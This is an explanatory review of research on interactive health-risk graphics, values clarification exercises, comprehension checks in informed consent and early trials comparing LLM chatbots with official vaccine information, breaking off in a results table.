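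In *Effects of game-like interactive graphics on risk perceptions and decisions*, Ancker, Weber and Kukafka (2011) tested graphics that people explored rather than drew. They recruited 165 people online or at a city hospital and showed them health risks in static or game-like graphics. In the main game, people clicked squares in a grid to reveal the stick figures underneath, and had to continue until they found one with the disease. The type of graphic made no difference to people's average risk estimates, how much at risk they felt, or whether they intended to take preventive action.

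People with low numeracy (skill and comfort with numbers) felt more at risk than people with high numeracy, except when they used the clickable grid. This result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the grid narrowed the gap, because it compares only whether each gap was statistically significant, not how large the gaps were.

Another result suggests that the game could mislead. When people rated their feelings straight after the search, those who had searched longer felt more at risk (correlation 0.57, P = .009). A long search should be reassuring, because it suggests that the disease is rare. On a grid of 100 squares, it takes about 8 clicks on average to find an affected figure if there are 12, and about 34 if there are only 2. People may have reacted to the suspense rather than to the rarity of the disease. However, this correlation and P value imply that only about 20 people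 were in the analysis.

### The thyroid cancer experiment

Zikmund-Fisher, Dickson and Witteman expected that drawing risks would help people choose the better of two treatments. Of the 3,371 members of a US internet panel who reached their survey, they excluded 17 who had had thyroid cancer. The rest imagined that they had the disease and could choose between two kinds of radiation, beam therapy and seed therapy. The treatments worked equally well, but each could cause fatigue or mouth and throat problems. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three sets of risks:

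| Condition | Fatigue: beam | Fatigue: seed | Mouth or throat problems: beam | Mouth or throat problems: seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-off | 12% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Mild dominance | 12% | 11% | 15% | 15% |
| Strong dominance | 12% | 11% | 21% | 15% |

An option is dominant if it is at least as good as the alternative in every respect and better in at least one. Seed therapy is slightly better on fatigue in all three conditions. In the strong dominance condition it is also clearly better on mouth and throat problems, so on these figures there is no reason to choose beam therapy. In the mild dominance condition the two treatments are equal on this second risk, and seed therapy is better only by one point on fatigue. In the trade-off condition neither treatment is dominant, so the choice depends on which side effect a person minds more.

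Half the participants saw the risks as finished icon arrays, which are grids of 100 blocks with one block colored for each person affected. The other half got the same percentages in numbers, along with all-gray grids, and had to click or drag to color in the right number of blocks. Each side effect had its own page with two graphs, one per treatment. People had to set the first graph on a page before they could go on, but they could continue with the second one blank or with either one wrong.

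| Outcome | Finished graphs | Graphs to fill in |
|---|---|---|
| Quit at the graphics pages | 3.5% | 23.1% |
| Median time on those pages, among people who went on | 52 seconds | 155 seconds |
| Finished the survey | 79.3% | 65.5% |
| Chose seed therapy in the strong dominance condition, among people who answered | 73.8% | 61.6% |
| The same, counting everyone assigned | 64.0% | 41.9% |

The interactive task took three times as long and led nearly a quarter of the people given it to drop out. Those who stayed were about 12 percentage points less likely to choose the better treatment.

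The last row counts everyone who didn't answer as not choosing the better treatment. In the strong dominance condition, 234 people chose seed therapy after filling in the graphs, which is 61.6% of the 380 who answered but only 41.9% of the 558 assigned to the task. With finished graphs, 343 chose it, which is 73.8% of the 465 who answered and 64.0% of the 536 assigned. Counting nonrespondents this way widens the gap from 12 percentage points to 22.

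Counting dropouts this way is harsh, since people who quit a survey haven't chosen the worse treatment. If the missing people in both groups had chosen at random, the gap would be about 13 points. But dropouts can't easily explain the result. If the people missing from the finished-graph group had chosen like the others in their group, all 178 people missing from the other group would have had to choose seed therapy for the two groups to be equal.

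The two groups' choices did not differ significantly in the mild dominance condition. In the trade-off condition, where seed therapy had the higher risk of mouth and throat problems, people who saw finished graphs were, if anything, less likely to choose it than people who filled in the graphs. So people who saw finished graphs responded more to the change in seed therapy's risks, choosing it more often when they were better and less often when they were worse. Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues confirmed this pattern after adjusting for numeracy and education (P < .001). More numerate people chose better overall, but filling in the graphs worsened their choices at least as much.

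A knowledge quiz alone would have detected little of this harm. When the survey asked which treatment had the higher risk of mouth and throat problems, 63.7% of people with finished graphs and 60.4% of the others answered correctly in the strong dominance condition, a difference well within chance. The gap was larger in the trade-off condition (51.6% against 43.8%), but only marginally significant after adjustment for numeracy. Remembering which risk is higher and acting on it seem to be partly separate, and the task affected people's choices more than their recall.

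### Why filling in a graph might not help

Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues suspect that people spent most of their attention working out what to do and had little left for what the figures meant. This is speculation after the event, but it fits the extra time people took and the number who quit. They also note that Natter and Berry used paper booklets and bar graphs, which are more familiar than icon arrays.

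Filling in the graphs also didn't require people to compare the treatments, although the decision did. A person can correctly color 21 blocks for one treatment and 15 for the other by copying one number at a time, without considering which treatment is worse. When someone looks at two finished graphs side by side, the only task is to compare them.

A clumsy interface may have contributed to the worse choices, since nobody outside the team had tested it for usability. Only 243 of the 380 people who answered in the strong dominance condition had filled in all four graphs correctly. Of those 243, 67.5% chose seed therapy, compared with 51% of those who had made a mistake or left a graph unfinished. Some in the second group must have chosen while looking at an incorrect graph.

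A better interface would therefore probably have reduced the harm, but there is little sign it would have produced a benefit. Even the people who completed the task perfectly did no better than those who saw finished graphs (67.5% against 73.8%, P = .08). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 13 points worse to 1 point better. This comparison should also favor the task, because people who can fill in four graphs without a mistake are probably more careful than average, while the finished-graph group included everyone.

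The main limitation is that nobody in the study had cancer. Participants were answering a survey for a chance at a modest prize. Real patients would have more reason to persist, so the dropout rate is weak evidence of what would happen in a clinic. Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues doubt that more motivation would make the interactive task helpful, given the results among people who did all of it correctly. That seems reasonable for this task, but they tested only one task with one interface, and a task that made people compare the treatments might work better.

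### Moving icons and compulsory buttons

The same group then tested whether animation would help. In *Animated Graphics for Comparing Two Risks*, Zikmund-Fisher, Witteman and colleagues (2012) analyzed answers from 4,198 people who had chosen between two other treatments for thyroid cancer. Both treatments caused fatigue in 11% of patients, but one caused mouth and throat problems in 16% and the other in 14%. Each participant saw one of ten versions of the icon arrays. Some versions grouped the colored blocks at the bottom of the grid. Others scattered them across it to show that side effects occur at random, and in some of these the blocks then shuffled or moved into a group.

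The table shows the versions most relevant here, with people divided into a less numerate and a more numerate half.

| Version | Chose better treatment: less / more numerate | Knew which had more mouth and throat problems: less / more numerate |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped, static | 74.3% / 84.8% | 46.9% / 65.1% |
| Grouped, blocks appear one by one | 75.2% / 86.3% | 54.9% / 69.8% |
| Scattered, static | 72.2% / 76.6% | 44.9% / 55.7% |
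| Scattered, shuffles by itself | 72.3% / 74.2% | 39.4% / 52.6% |
| Scattered, user must press a button to shuffle | 72.9% / 67.6% | 34.6% / 48.6% |
| Shuffles by itself, then settles | 76.4% / 82.9% | 53.0% / 64.9% |
| User must press a button to shuffle, then settles | 73.3% / 75.8% | 42.9% / 54.8% |

No animation did significantly better than the plain grouped picture, and the version that made people press a button did worst. Most of the harm came from scattering the blocks, which makes them hard to count. This may be why more numerate people's choices suffered most, since other research suggests they tend to judge risk by counting.

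The experiment also tests a small interactive task fairly cleanly, because two pairs of versions differ only in whether the blocks shuffled by themselves or the user had to press a button first. Comparing each pair on choice and two kinds of knowledge, in each half of the sample, gives 12 comparisons. People who had to press the button did worse in 11 of them. The comparisons aren't independent, because the same people answered all three questions, and the researchers didn't plan this test. Still, nothing suggests that pressing the button, which gave people no new information, helped them take in what they saw.

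People didn't enjoy the more elaborate versions either. On a scale from 0 to 9, more numerate people rated the static grouped picture 7.2 and the one with the shuffle button 4.8.

Witteman, Fuhrel-Forbis and colleagues (2014) got somewhat better results in *Animated Randomness, Avatars, Movement, and Personalization in Risk Graphics*, where people looked at one risk instead of comparing two. They showed 3,630 adults their own 10-year risk of heart disease or stroke. Animated blocks that appeared at random positions and then settled into a group brought people's feelings of risk slightly closer to their actual risk. Among people whose risk was above 30%, the animation raised the average feeling of risk from 4.1 to 4.6 on a scale from 0 to 9, but lowered the share who could later recall their figure to within 5 points from 76% to 64%. Across all participants, it slightly weakened intentions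 to live more healthily. The effects on risk feelings and recall were no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded people at the extremes of risk.

### Checkboxes that most people ignored

In *Does Interaction Improve Bayesian Reasoning with Visualization?*, Mosca, Ottley and Chang (2021) found no benefit from more useful controls. They asked online workers to work out what a positive test result means, a problem most people find hard. In a group of 100 people, 6 have a disease, and 4 of those 6 test positive. Of the 94 healthy people, 16 also test positive, so only 4 of the 20 people who test positive have the disease.

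Everyone saw an icon array of the 100 people. In the first experiment, which had 472 participants, some could also use checkboxes to hide the groups they didn't need. Of those with checkboxes, 53% got both answers right, compared with 57% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Only 43% of the people who had checkboxes used them. Those who did were right 70% of the time, compared with 40% for those who ignored them and an average of 57% for people who never had them. The most likely explanation for the gap between users and non-users is that careful people both click more and answer better. The same problem affected comparisons between users and non-users of the prostate websites.

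A second experiment tested five kinds of interaction on 1,980 people, including dragging labels onto the picture and highlighting a group by hovering over the text. None improved accuracy. Hovering significantly reduced it among people with high spatial ability, as measured by a paper-folding test. That result is less certain because Mosca and colleagues reused the static group from the first experiment. Those participants had earned $1.80 plus a bonus for correct answers, while the new ones earned $0.80 plus the same bonus, so the static group may have tried harder.

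Of the 181 studies of health-probability graphics in a 2024 review by Ancker, Benda and Zikmund-Fisher, only 24 used animation or interaction. The review grouped these graphics by whether they simulate experience, show randomness, direct attention or make people think harder. It also found no strong evidence that any of the four types improves understanding, risk perception or behavior compared with static graphics. Letting people change their own risk factors in an online calculator didn't make their risk perceptions more accurate than giving them similar information without the calculator.

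Many of the favorable studies compared an interactive graphic with numbers alone, so the benefit could have come from the graphic rather than its interactivity. One study that did compare against a static graphic had only 36 participants, all university students. The reviewers' conclusion is more credible because two of them, Ancker and Zikmund-Fisher, had built interactive graphics and hoped they would work. The reviewers suggest that movement and clicking may distract people from judging how large a probability is. They also allow that the best designs may not have been tested yet.

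### Simulations that changed minds

The strongest result in favor of interaction comes from Germany. In *Vaccination Intention Following Receipt of Vaccine Information Through Interactive Simulation vs Text*, Wegwarth, Mansmann and colleagues (2023) randomized 1,255 unvaccinated adults who were undecided about the COVID-19 vaccine to either explore its benefits and harms in an interactive simulation or read the same information as text. Afterwards, 32.6% of the simulation group and 18.0% of the text group viewed the balance between benefits and harms more favorably. Intention to get vaccinated rose among 19.5% and 15.3%, respectively.

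This is a sizable effect on people's views, but it isn't evidence that they understood more, because the study didn't test knowledge. The simulation group also started out more negative, which left more room for improvement, although Wegwarth and colleagues adjusted for this. Because the other group got text, some of the benefit may have come from the visual display of the risks.

An earlier study, *Educating physicians on strong opioids by descriptive versus simulated-experience formats* (Wegwarth, Spies and colleagues, 2022), randomly assigned 300 general practitioners and 300 pain specialists to learn about the benefits and harms of long-term opioids from either a simulation or a table. Both formats improved the doctors' estimates about equally, but nine months later, doctors who had used the simulation reported prescribing fewer opioids than those who had used the table.

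The participants were doctors reporting on their own prescribing, so the result may not apply to patients. The table also wasn't fully static, since its numbers stayed hidden until the doctor moved the mouse over them. If simulation does change behavior without improving knowledge, that is useful for a health campaign with a clear goal but harder to justify in a decision aid, which is supposed to leave the choice to the patient.

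### Risk games in a real decision aid

Most experiments with lay people used imaginary illnesses or puzzles. As late as 2013, *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for developers of decision aids, identified no published study that had tried interactive risk formats in an actual aid. RealRisks, a Columbia University website for women deciding about breast cancer prevention, does use them.

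*Why Breast Cancer Risk by the Numbers Is Not Enough* (Kukafka, Yi and colleagues, 2015) describes two games in RealRisks that build on the clickable grid Rita Kukafka had helped develop. The player sees 100 women and clicks on them until she finds one with breast cancer, then keeps clicking to get a feel for a risk such as 12 in 100.

A single search is a poor guide to the risk, so it matters whether players continue after finding the first affected woman. With 12 affected women among 100, about 23% of players would find one within two clicks, while about one in eight would need more than 15. A player who stopped after finding one could conclude that breast cancer was very common or quite rare.

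Kukafka and colleagues tried the aid on 34 women in New York, 41% of whom had low numeracy. The women's average estimate of their own five-year risk fell from 10.4% to 5.3%, still nearly five times the calculated average of 1.1%. The share who estimated their lifetime risk accurately rose from 52% to 70%, but in so small a group that could be chance (P = .10). There was no control group, and the women also followed a story about a patient and her doctor, so the games may not have caused these changes.

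Some of the women also rejected the idea that a calculation could capture their risk. One put everyone's risk at 100% because anyone can get breast cancer. A game that shows what 12 in 100 looks like doesn't address that objection.

The games remained part of the aid, and in the version described in *Patient and Clinician Decision Support to Increase Genetic Counseling*, they show a woman her own calculated risk. Researchers then tested RealRisks in a trial called MiCHOICE, reported in July by Crew, Anderson and Arnold (2026) in *Cluster randomized controlled trial of decision support for breast cancer chemoprevention, MiCHOICE*. The patients had breast lesions that put them at high risk of cancer and were deciding whether to take a drug to lower that risk. The researchers randomized clinics instead of individual women. In one group of clinics, women got RealRisks and their clinicians got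 a separate support tool. In the other, women got standard educational material.

| Outcome | RealRisks and clinician tool | Standard education | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed choice at 6 months | 35% | 27% | .20 |
| Informed choice at 12 months | 37% | 25% | .05 |
| Accurate risk perception at 6 months | 31% | 21% | .03 |
| Adequate knowledge of the drugs at 6 months | 33% | 23% | .04 |
| Had started a drug by 12 months | 50% | 52% | – |

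RealRisks and the clinician tool together improved risk perception and knowledge a little. With them, 31% of women had an accurate idea of their risk, compared with 21% in the control group, so more than two-thirds still did not. The ratio is about 1.5, less than the average of 1.94 for decision aids of all kinds in the 2024 Cochrane review. The comparison is across different trials, and the women in MiCHOICE had had six months to forget, but there is no sign that an aid with risk games is unusually good at improving risk perception, which is what the games are meant to do.

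The result for informed choice, the trial's main outcome, is inconclusive. Only 287 of the 412 women enrolled were included in this analysis at six months. The P value implies a 95% confidence interval from about 4 points worse to 20 points better, so the trial could have missed a worthwhile benefit. About half the women in each group started a drug, perhaps because most were seeing breast specialists, who may have explained the options well without the tools.

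MiCHOICE tested the whole RealRisks package against standard education, so it doesn't contradict the thyroid cancer experiment. To find out what the games contributed, researchers would need to randomize women between RealRisks as it is and a version that replaces the games with a finished picture of the 100 women.

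## Exercises and quizzes that put questions to the patient

In the thyroid cancer experiment, people copied numbers into a graph, which gave them no information that wasn't already on the page. Other interactive elements collect information from patients that the program doesn't have, such as what matters to them (through a values exercise) or what they have understood (through a quiz).

### How values exercises work

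*Clarifying Values*, the 2021 review by Holly Witteman's team, lists 13 kinds of explicit values clarification exercise, which differ mainly in whether they require people to make trade-offs.

In a **rating** exercise, the patient marks how much each feature of the options matters to him, usually on a slider. He can rate everything as very important, which doesn't help him choose. **Ranking** makes him put the features in order, but doesn't show whether the first matters slightly more than the second or ten times as much. People also rank the top and bottom of a long list more reliably than the middle, according to *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid* (Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues, 2024).

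Trade-off questions measure how much a person would give up for better health. In a time trade-off, a man who expects to live 20 years with incontinence might say he would give up two of them to spend the rest in full health. Each year with incontinence is then worth 18/20, or 0.9, of a healthy year to him. In a standard gamble, he says what risk of immediate death he would accept for a chance of perfect health.

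**Conjoint analysis** works out people's priorities from their choices between made-up treatments. One treatment might have almost no side effects but leave it uncertain whether the cancer is gone, while another has severe side effects but gives more certainty. A patient who prefers the second must value the extra certainty more than avoiding the side effects. In the adaptive version, the program uses earlier answers to pick pairs that the patient should find about equally attractive, since those answers reveal the most. After a series of choices, it estimates how much each feature matters to the patient.

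*Embedding a Choice Experiment in an Online Decision Aid or Tool* (Wickramasekera, Shackley and Rowen, 2025) covers 22 tools built on choice experiments, 10 of which used an adaptive version. Sixteen showed patients how important each treatment feature seemed to be to them, but only five ranked the treatments by how well they fitted the patient's preferences.

Tools that calculate a fit use **multicriteria decision analysis**. In an invented example, a man with early prostate cancer is choosing between surgery and active surveillance (regular tests, with treatment only if the cancer progresses). He divides 100 points among three features. The tool's designers have already scored each option from 0 to 10 on each feature.

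| Feature | His weight | Surgery | Surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the cancer now | 30 | 9 | 4 |
| Avoiding urinary and sexual problems | 50 | 3 | 9 |
| Avoiding repeated tests | 20 | 7 | 3 |
| **Weighted score** | | **5.6** | **6.3** |

Surgery scores (0.3 × 9) + (0.5 × 3) + (0.2 × 7) = 5.6, and surveillance scores (0.3 × 4) + (0.5 × 9) + (0.2 × 3) = 6.3, so the program would show surveillance as the better fit for him. If he moved 10 points from avoiding side effects to removing the cancer, surgery would score higher, 6.2 to 5.8. Few people could say with confidence whether they would give avoiding side effects 50 points or 40.

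### Whether the exercises help

*Clarifying Values* is better evidence on this question than the 2025 network meta-analysis because Witteman's team included only randomized trials that tested an exercise separately from the rest of the aid.

The review's estimate of about 4 fewer mismatches per 100 people means that about 25 people would have to do an exercise to prevent one mismatch. Results were fairly consistent across trials (I² was 28%), but only 11 of the 43 trials reported the data needed for this estimate. The standardized mean difference for decisional conflict was 0.20, or about 3 points out of 100 if the standard deviation is 15. Many participants were also making hypothetical decisions, which the reviewers say heavily influenced their main findings.

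One trial with real patients tested the same computer aid with and without exercises. In *The Impact of Explicit Values Clarification Exercises in a Patient Decision Aid*, Feldman-Stewart, Tong and colleagues (2012) randomized 156 men with early prostate cancer. All got the same information, and 81 also did two exercises, in which they ranked the features affecting their decision and then used bars to show how much weight each deserved.

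The exercises made no difference at first. According to the conference abstract *The Impact of Values Clarification in a Decision Aid* (2010), decisional conflict fell from about 41 to about 25 out of 100 in both groups as the men used the aid. After deciding with their doctors, men in the exercise group felt better prepared than the others (31.5 against 28.9 on a scale from 8 to 40, P = .02). Regret was similar in both groups after three months but lower in the exercise group after more than a year (7.2 against 8.5 on a scale from 5 to 25, P = .047).

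A delay is plausible, since a man can't know whether he regrets a treatment until he has lived with its effects. But the benefit looks suspiciously large. The difference in regret is 6.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, while the 2024 Cochrane review found that whole decision aids reduced regret by 1.2 points compared with usual care. Two exercises are unlikely to reduce regret five times as much as an entire aid. Some of the benefit may be chance, because the P value implies a confidence interval from almost zero to about 13 points and the researchers tested several outcomes at several times.

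Patients may also differ in ways the average doesn't show. In interviews for *The 'Value' of Values Clarification in a Decision Aid* (2009), some men found one exercise particularly helpful and others preferred the second, but the researchers thought it would be very difficult to predict which exercise would help which patient.

Yılmaz and colleagues compared three versions of an aid for lung cancer treatment: one with no exercise, one with a ranking exercise and one with 12 conjoint choices. The 282 participants had had other cancers and imagined choosing between surgery and a precise form of radiotherapy. Average decisional conflict was 20 with no exercise, 21 with ranking and 25 with conjoint choices, but the differences were not significant. There was little conflict to reduce, since it was already low in the group with no exercise.

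The conjoint group did better on values-choice agreement, with odds of a matching preference about 2.4 times those of the group with no exercise. However, the researchers measured values differently across the groups. In the conjoint group they used the feature the conjoint task identified as most important, while in the other groups they mostly used the feature people ranked first. Someone who has just made 12 choices between treatments will probably make a similar choice when asked for a preference, so the better match could come from how the researchers measured values. They also added values-choice agreement as an outcome after collecting the data.

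Numeracy also seemed to matter, as less numerate people had lower decisional conflict with the conjoint task than with no exercise, while more numerate people had higher conflict. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, so the finding is only a lead for further work, but it suggests that a demanding task doesn't always disadvantage less numerate people.

### Healium

The Healium trial is harder to interpret because its comparator was also an interactive website. In *Preference Elicitation and Treatment Decision-Making Among Men Diagnosed With Prostate Cancer* (2023), Diefenbach reports on 327 men with localized prostate cancer who had not yet chosen a treatment. Half used Healium, which takes 10 to 13 minutes. Each man first indicates whether he wants treatment now or would rather wait, then sees four or five features of that choice. He moves a slider to show how much each feature would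 bother him, and a colored circle grows with his rating. If a treatment's side effects would bother him a great deal, the program suggests that the treatment doesn't fit his preferences and gives him the option to go back or start again.

The other half used Healing Choices, an older website from the same team. It is laid out as a virtual health center with a library, doctors' offices and videos of survivors. It has several hours of content but no preference exercise, so the trial compared a short exercise with a large collection of information.

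Decisional conflict fell significantly in both groups over six weeks, and Diefenbach concludes that Healium reduces it as successfully as Healing Choices does. The evidence for this is weak. The trial had no group without an aid, and conflict would probably have fallen without either website because many of the men would have chosen a treatment by then. The team also did not set a limit on how much worse Healium could do and still count as equally good.

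The trial conditions also put Healing Choices at a disadvantage. Staff asked the men to arrive 45 minutes before their appointments, which is not enough time for a website with hours of material, and 27 of the 156 men in that group got a paper version because of a server fault. If Healium did equally well under these conditions, it could still be the better choice for a busy clinic.

A larger gap is that the trial didn't measure whether the men's treatments fitted their preferences. Healium is meant to help men choose in line with what they care about, but the trial measured decisional conflict, satisfaction, preparation for the decision and mood. A man could score well on all of these even if the program had steered him away from the treatment that suited him.

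### Whether an exercise can impose preferences

A common worry about values exercises is that they may shape the views they are meant to discover. A patient who has never thought about incontinence may form a view of it while answering, and the designers decide which features to include, how to describe them and which trade-offs to pose. The 2013 review that preceded Witteman's, also called *Clarifying Values*, found that developers rarely cited a theory for their exercises, and it could not identify a best way to design an exercise.

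Some trials support the worry. In one by Michael Pignone's team, listed in the 2021 review, men considering prostate screening did one of two exercises. Those who chose between made-up screening tests became slightly less likely to name dying as the most important feature, while rating and ranking the features made dying seem more important. Because the trial was randomized, the men's earlier values can't explain this difference, so the type of exercise affected what they said they cared about. Neither exercise changed how many intended to be screened, however.

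In Yılmaz and colleagues' experiment, the conjoint task changed people's treatment preferences. On a scale from 0 (strong preference for surgery) to 10 (strong preference for radiotherapy), the conjoint group averaged 5.0 and the group with no exercise averaged 6.3. In the results section, the researchers write that the task moved people toward radiotherapy, but these averages show a shift toward surgery. They suggest the task may have made the main benefit of surgery, greater certainty that the cancer is gone, more obvious. If so, the task taught people something. It might also have exaggerated that benefit by mentioning it in one pair after another, and the trial can't distinguish between these two effects.

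Programs that name the best-fitting option can also appear to improve values-choice agreement without clarifying anyone's values. Suppose a faulty program assigns people random priorities and tells them which of two treatments fits those priorities. If 30% follow its advice and the other 70% match it half the time by chance, agreement is 30 + 35 = 65%, up from the 50% expected if nobody followed it. Researchers who measured agreement using the program's priorities would report a 15-point improvement.

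Decision analysis had the best results for values-choice agreement in the 2021 review (P = .01). Witteman's team acknowledges that this may be because what these programs do is similar to what researchers then measure. The benefit might still be real, since a patient with several conflicting priorities could easily combine them wrongly. A better test would measure people's values separately, some weeks later, and check whether the treatment still fitted them.

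The main reply to the worry is that static aids influence preferences too. A leaflet that puts deaths on the first page and side effects on the third affects what readers care about, but less visibly than an exercise does. With an exercise, patients can at least see the priorities attributed to them. Healium lets men change their ratings and see the effect, and in one of the trials in the 2021 review, men preferred an exercise that showed how the options fitted their values over one that didn't. If exercises often pushed people into treatments they didn't want, they should increase regret, but Feldman-Stewart and colleagues found, if anything, less regret.

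This reply works better for an exercise that shows people their priorities than for one that tells them which treatment fits. Yılmaz and colleagues chose not to tell people which treatment fit because they thought it might steer them too much. A program that does tell them could also show how close the result is. The man in the worked example should know that moving 10 points would reverse his result, and he should be able to add a feature that the designers left out.

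### Asking patients to show that they understand

Decision aids usually help people choose between options. A patient asked to consent to a procedure instead approves or refuses an action that a doctor has already proposed. This makes consent the nearest medical parallel to approving an AI system's plan. Consent is valid only if patients understand what they are agreeing to, but Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021), in *The reality of informed consent*, report that patients have a limited understanding of the basic components of consent.

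One of the two main ways to check a patient's understanding is a test with feedback, in which the patient answers questions and gets corrections. A Finnish team led by Kesänen gave patients awaiting spinal surgery a knowledge test, returned it with corrections, and had a nurse go through it with them by phone. Gyomber's team in Australia built a test into a computer presentation on prostate removal. A wrong answer took the patient back to the relevant information, and he couldn't continue until he got the question right.

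In **teach-back**, the patient explains the plan in his own words. If he says the operation guarantees that the cancer won't return, the surgeon corrects him and asks him to explain it again. Unlike a quiz, which can catch only the mistakes its writers anticipated, teach-back can reveal unexpected ones. In one version, led by Bennett, patients had to repeat 12 key points without error before a spinal injection.

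A review of 52 studies from 2008 to 2018 counted how often such methods improved comprehension significantly compared with standard consent, usually a conversation and a form to sign.

| Type of intervention | Improved comprehension | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Written | 6 of 14 | 43% |
| Audiovisual | 15 of 27 | 56% |
| Several components | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| Interactive digital | 11 of 13 | 85% |
| Conversation with a test or teach-back | 3 of 3 | 100% |

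The reviewers also grouped all 60 interventions by interactivity. The success rate was 53% for non-interactive interventions, 78% for interactive ones without testing or teach-back, and 100% for the eight with either. *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* calls the review a meta-analysis, but the reviewers didn't pool the results, because the trials used such different interventions and quizzes.

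### Why counting successes can mislead

A count of significant results doesn't show how large the effects were. The largest teach-back trial, led by Fink, enrolled 575 patients who were about to have one of four operations. Those who did teach-back scored 71.4% on a comprehension test, compared with 68.2% for the others (P = .03), so the trial counted as a success. Khan's trial of a one-page sheet about hand surgery, with 114 patients, counted as a failure because recall of risks was 85% with the sheet and 79% without it (P = .1). The sheet's effect was about twice that of teach-back, though the two trials used different tests.

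The "3 of 3" count also includes Fink's result and Kesänen's as one success each, so readers can't tell from it whether to expect a gain of 3 percentage points or 23. Kesänen's patients scored 21.6 out of 27 on admission, compared with 15.4 for the control group, and this 23-point difference had barely shrunk six months later.

The number of patients also affects the count. A trial with 50 patients per group has about a 32% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, compared with 80% for a trial with 175 per group. If researchers tested one method in large trials and an equally good one in small trials, the first would seem far more successful. Pooling avoids this by averaging the effects and giving larger trials more weight.

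Small counts are unreliable too. If teach-back had the same 56% chance of success as an audiovisual aid, three successes out of three would happen about one time in six. The difference between written and interactive digital interventions is stronger evidence, but with only 14 and 13 interventions, it is barely significant (P = .046 by Fisher's exact test).

Pooling the results wouldn't solve every problem. Most of the interactive programs were added to standard consent, so patients spent longer on the subject. A tablet program about kidney transplants took 47 minutes on average. Answering quiz questions also gave patients practice for the researchers' test. Some benefits faded. Patients who used an interactive module on sinus surgery recalled 4.9 risks immediately afterwards, compared with 3.5 in the control group, but later they recalled 3.2, compared with 2.9. The reviewers counted this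 trial as a success. They rated none of the 52 studies as having a low risk of bias.

A few trials compared formats directly, and their results are mixed:

- Bennett's patients scored 7.4 out of 10 after teach-back, 7.3 after looking at a set of diagrams, and 5.5 after standard consent. The reviewers judged that this trial wasn't properly randomized.
- In Cornoiu's trial of consent for knee surgery, with 61 patients, people scored 98% after an interactive program, 88% after a scripted conversation and 76% after a written page with the same core information. The program also had narration and animations.
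- In Shukla's trial on cataract surgery, patients scored 10.8 out of 12 with a sheet written at a second-grade reading level, 10.6 with a video, 9.1 with an eighth-grade sheet and 7.7 with a conversation alone.

The cataract result suggests that simple wording can provide much of the benefit people expect from technology. But Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, describe ordinary research consent forms as long, legalistic and written at an 11th-grade level.

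Checking understanding probably helps, because it gives doctors a chance to correct patients' mistakes. It is unclear how much it helps or whether it works better than a very simple leaflet. The three interventions that combined conversation with testing or teach-back lengthened consultations by 2.3, 2.6 and 21 minutes. In a 2021 survey cited in the teach-back review, only 17% of internal medicine residents said they routinely checked understanding by asking patients to explain their discharge plans.

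Most of the trials also didn't test part of what consent requires. Of the 52 studies, 44 tested whether patients understood the risks, 18 the benefits and only 16 the alternatives. A patient who can list every risk of an operation but doesn't know he could decline it can't give informed consent. Global Family Doctor's *Interventions effective for promoting informed consent*, a summary of a 2013 Cochrane review, reports that only one of 65 studies tried to measure informed consent as a whole.

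### Digital consent in 2025 and 2026

Newer trials mostly test videos, so they offer little evidence on whether asking questions helps. The largest, *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension* (Gouda, Glover and colleagues, 2026), randomized 1,535 people who were deciding whether to join a research study. They received either text alone or text with one of three videos, featuring a physician, a patient or an animation. Neither consent rates nor comprehension differed significantly between the groups. Comprehension averaged 86%, but that figure covers only the 884 people who consented. The trial would therefore have missed it if the videos helped some people understand the study well enough to decline.

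Trials in surgery have been more favorable. Von Hertzberg-Boelch, Fuchs and colleagues (2025) found in *An informational video for informed consent improves patient comprehension* that adding a video to standard consent helped patients understand hip replacement. *Video-enhanced informed consent improves patient comprehension in reverse total shoulder arthroplasty* (2026) reports a similar benefit. The researchers describe the study as a randomized trial, but they assigned patients by date of surgery. Patients operated on between April and August 2023 saw the video, and those operated on between October 2023 and January 2025 did not. Any other change at the hospital between those periods could have affected the result.

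Programs that ask questions are still rare in this research. Goldschmitt, Gleim and colleagues (2025), in *Digitalizing informed consent in healthcare*, found 27 studies of digital consent for medical care. Eight tested AI tools such as chatbots. Of the rest, six tested videos and only three tested interactive web applications. One application had buttons for "I don't understand this", which alerted a doctor, and "I feel worried", which alerted a nurse. This is an easy way to direct staff to the patients who need them, but it relies on patients noticing that they are confused. A man who wrongly believes that surgery guarantees a cure won't press the first button, but a quiz or teach-back might reveal his error.

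Quiz results also depend on which questions are asked. *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research* compared video with written consent using 11 factual questions and one that required an inference. People answered about 90% of the factual questions correctly with either format, but only about 35% got the inference right. One question is weak evidence, and it may just have been a hard one. Still, a consent program that asked only the factual questions would have passed nearly everyone, including many people who got the inference wrong.

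## AI chatbots against leaflets and booklets

A chatbot that runs on a large language model generates text in reply to whatever the user types, so it can respond to any question, while a quiz or a values exercise can respond only to answers its designers expected. A man deciding about PSA testing could ask whether it matters that his father had prostate cancer at 80, which few leaflets would cover. Nearly one in three Americans uses AI tools for health information and advice, according to Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania.

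Few trials have compared a chatbot with good written material. In most of these, the researchers wanted people to accept a vaccine or a screening test, so the results show how well chatbots persuade people rather than how well they help them choose.

### Chatbots against official vaccine information

Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials*, randomized 1,297 parents in the US, Canada and the UK. Each had a child who was old enough for the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cervical and throat cancer, but had not, or might not have, received it. Some parents got no message, some read their own government's material on the vaccine, and the rest talked to one of two chatbots running on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. One chatbot used the model's default style, with long replies and bullet points, and the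 other gave short, conversational replies. The parents then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to vaccinate the child within 12 months.

| Compared with no message | Immediate rise in intention, SMD (95% confidence interval) | Intention still higher at 45 days |
|---|---|---|
| Official written material | 0.53 (0.36 to 0.70) | Yes |
| Chatbot, default style | 0.48 (0.30 to 0.65) | No |
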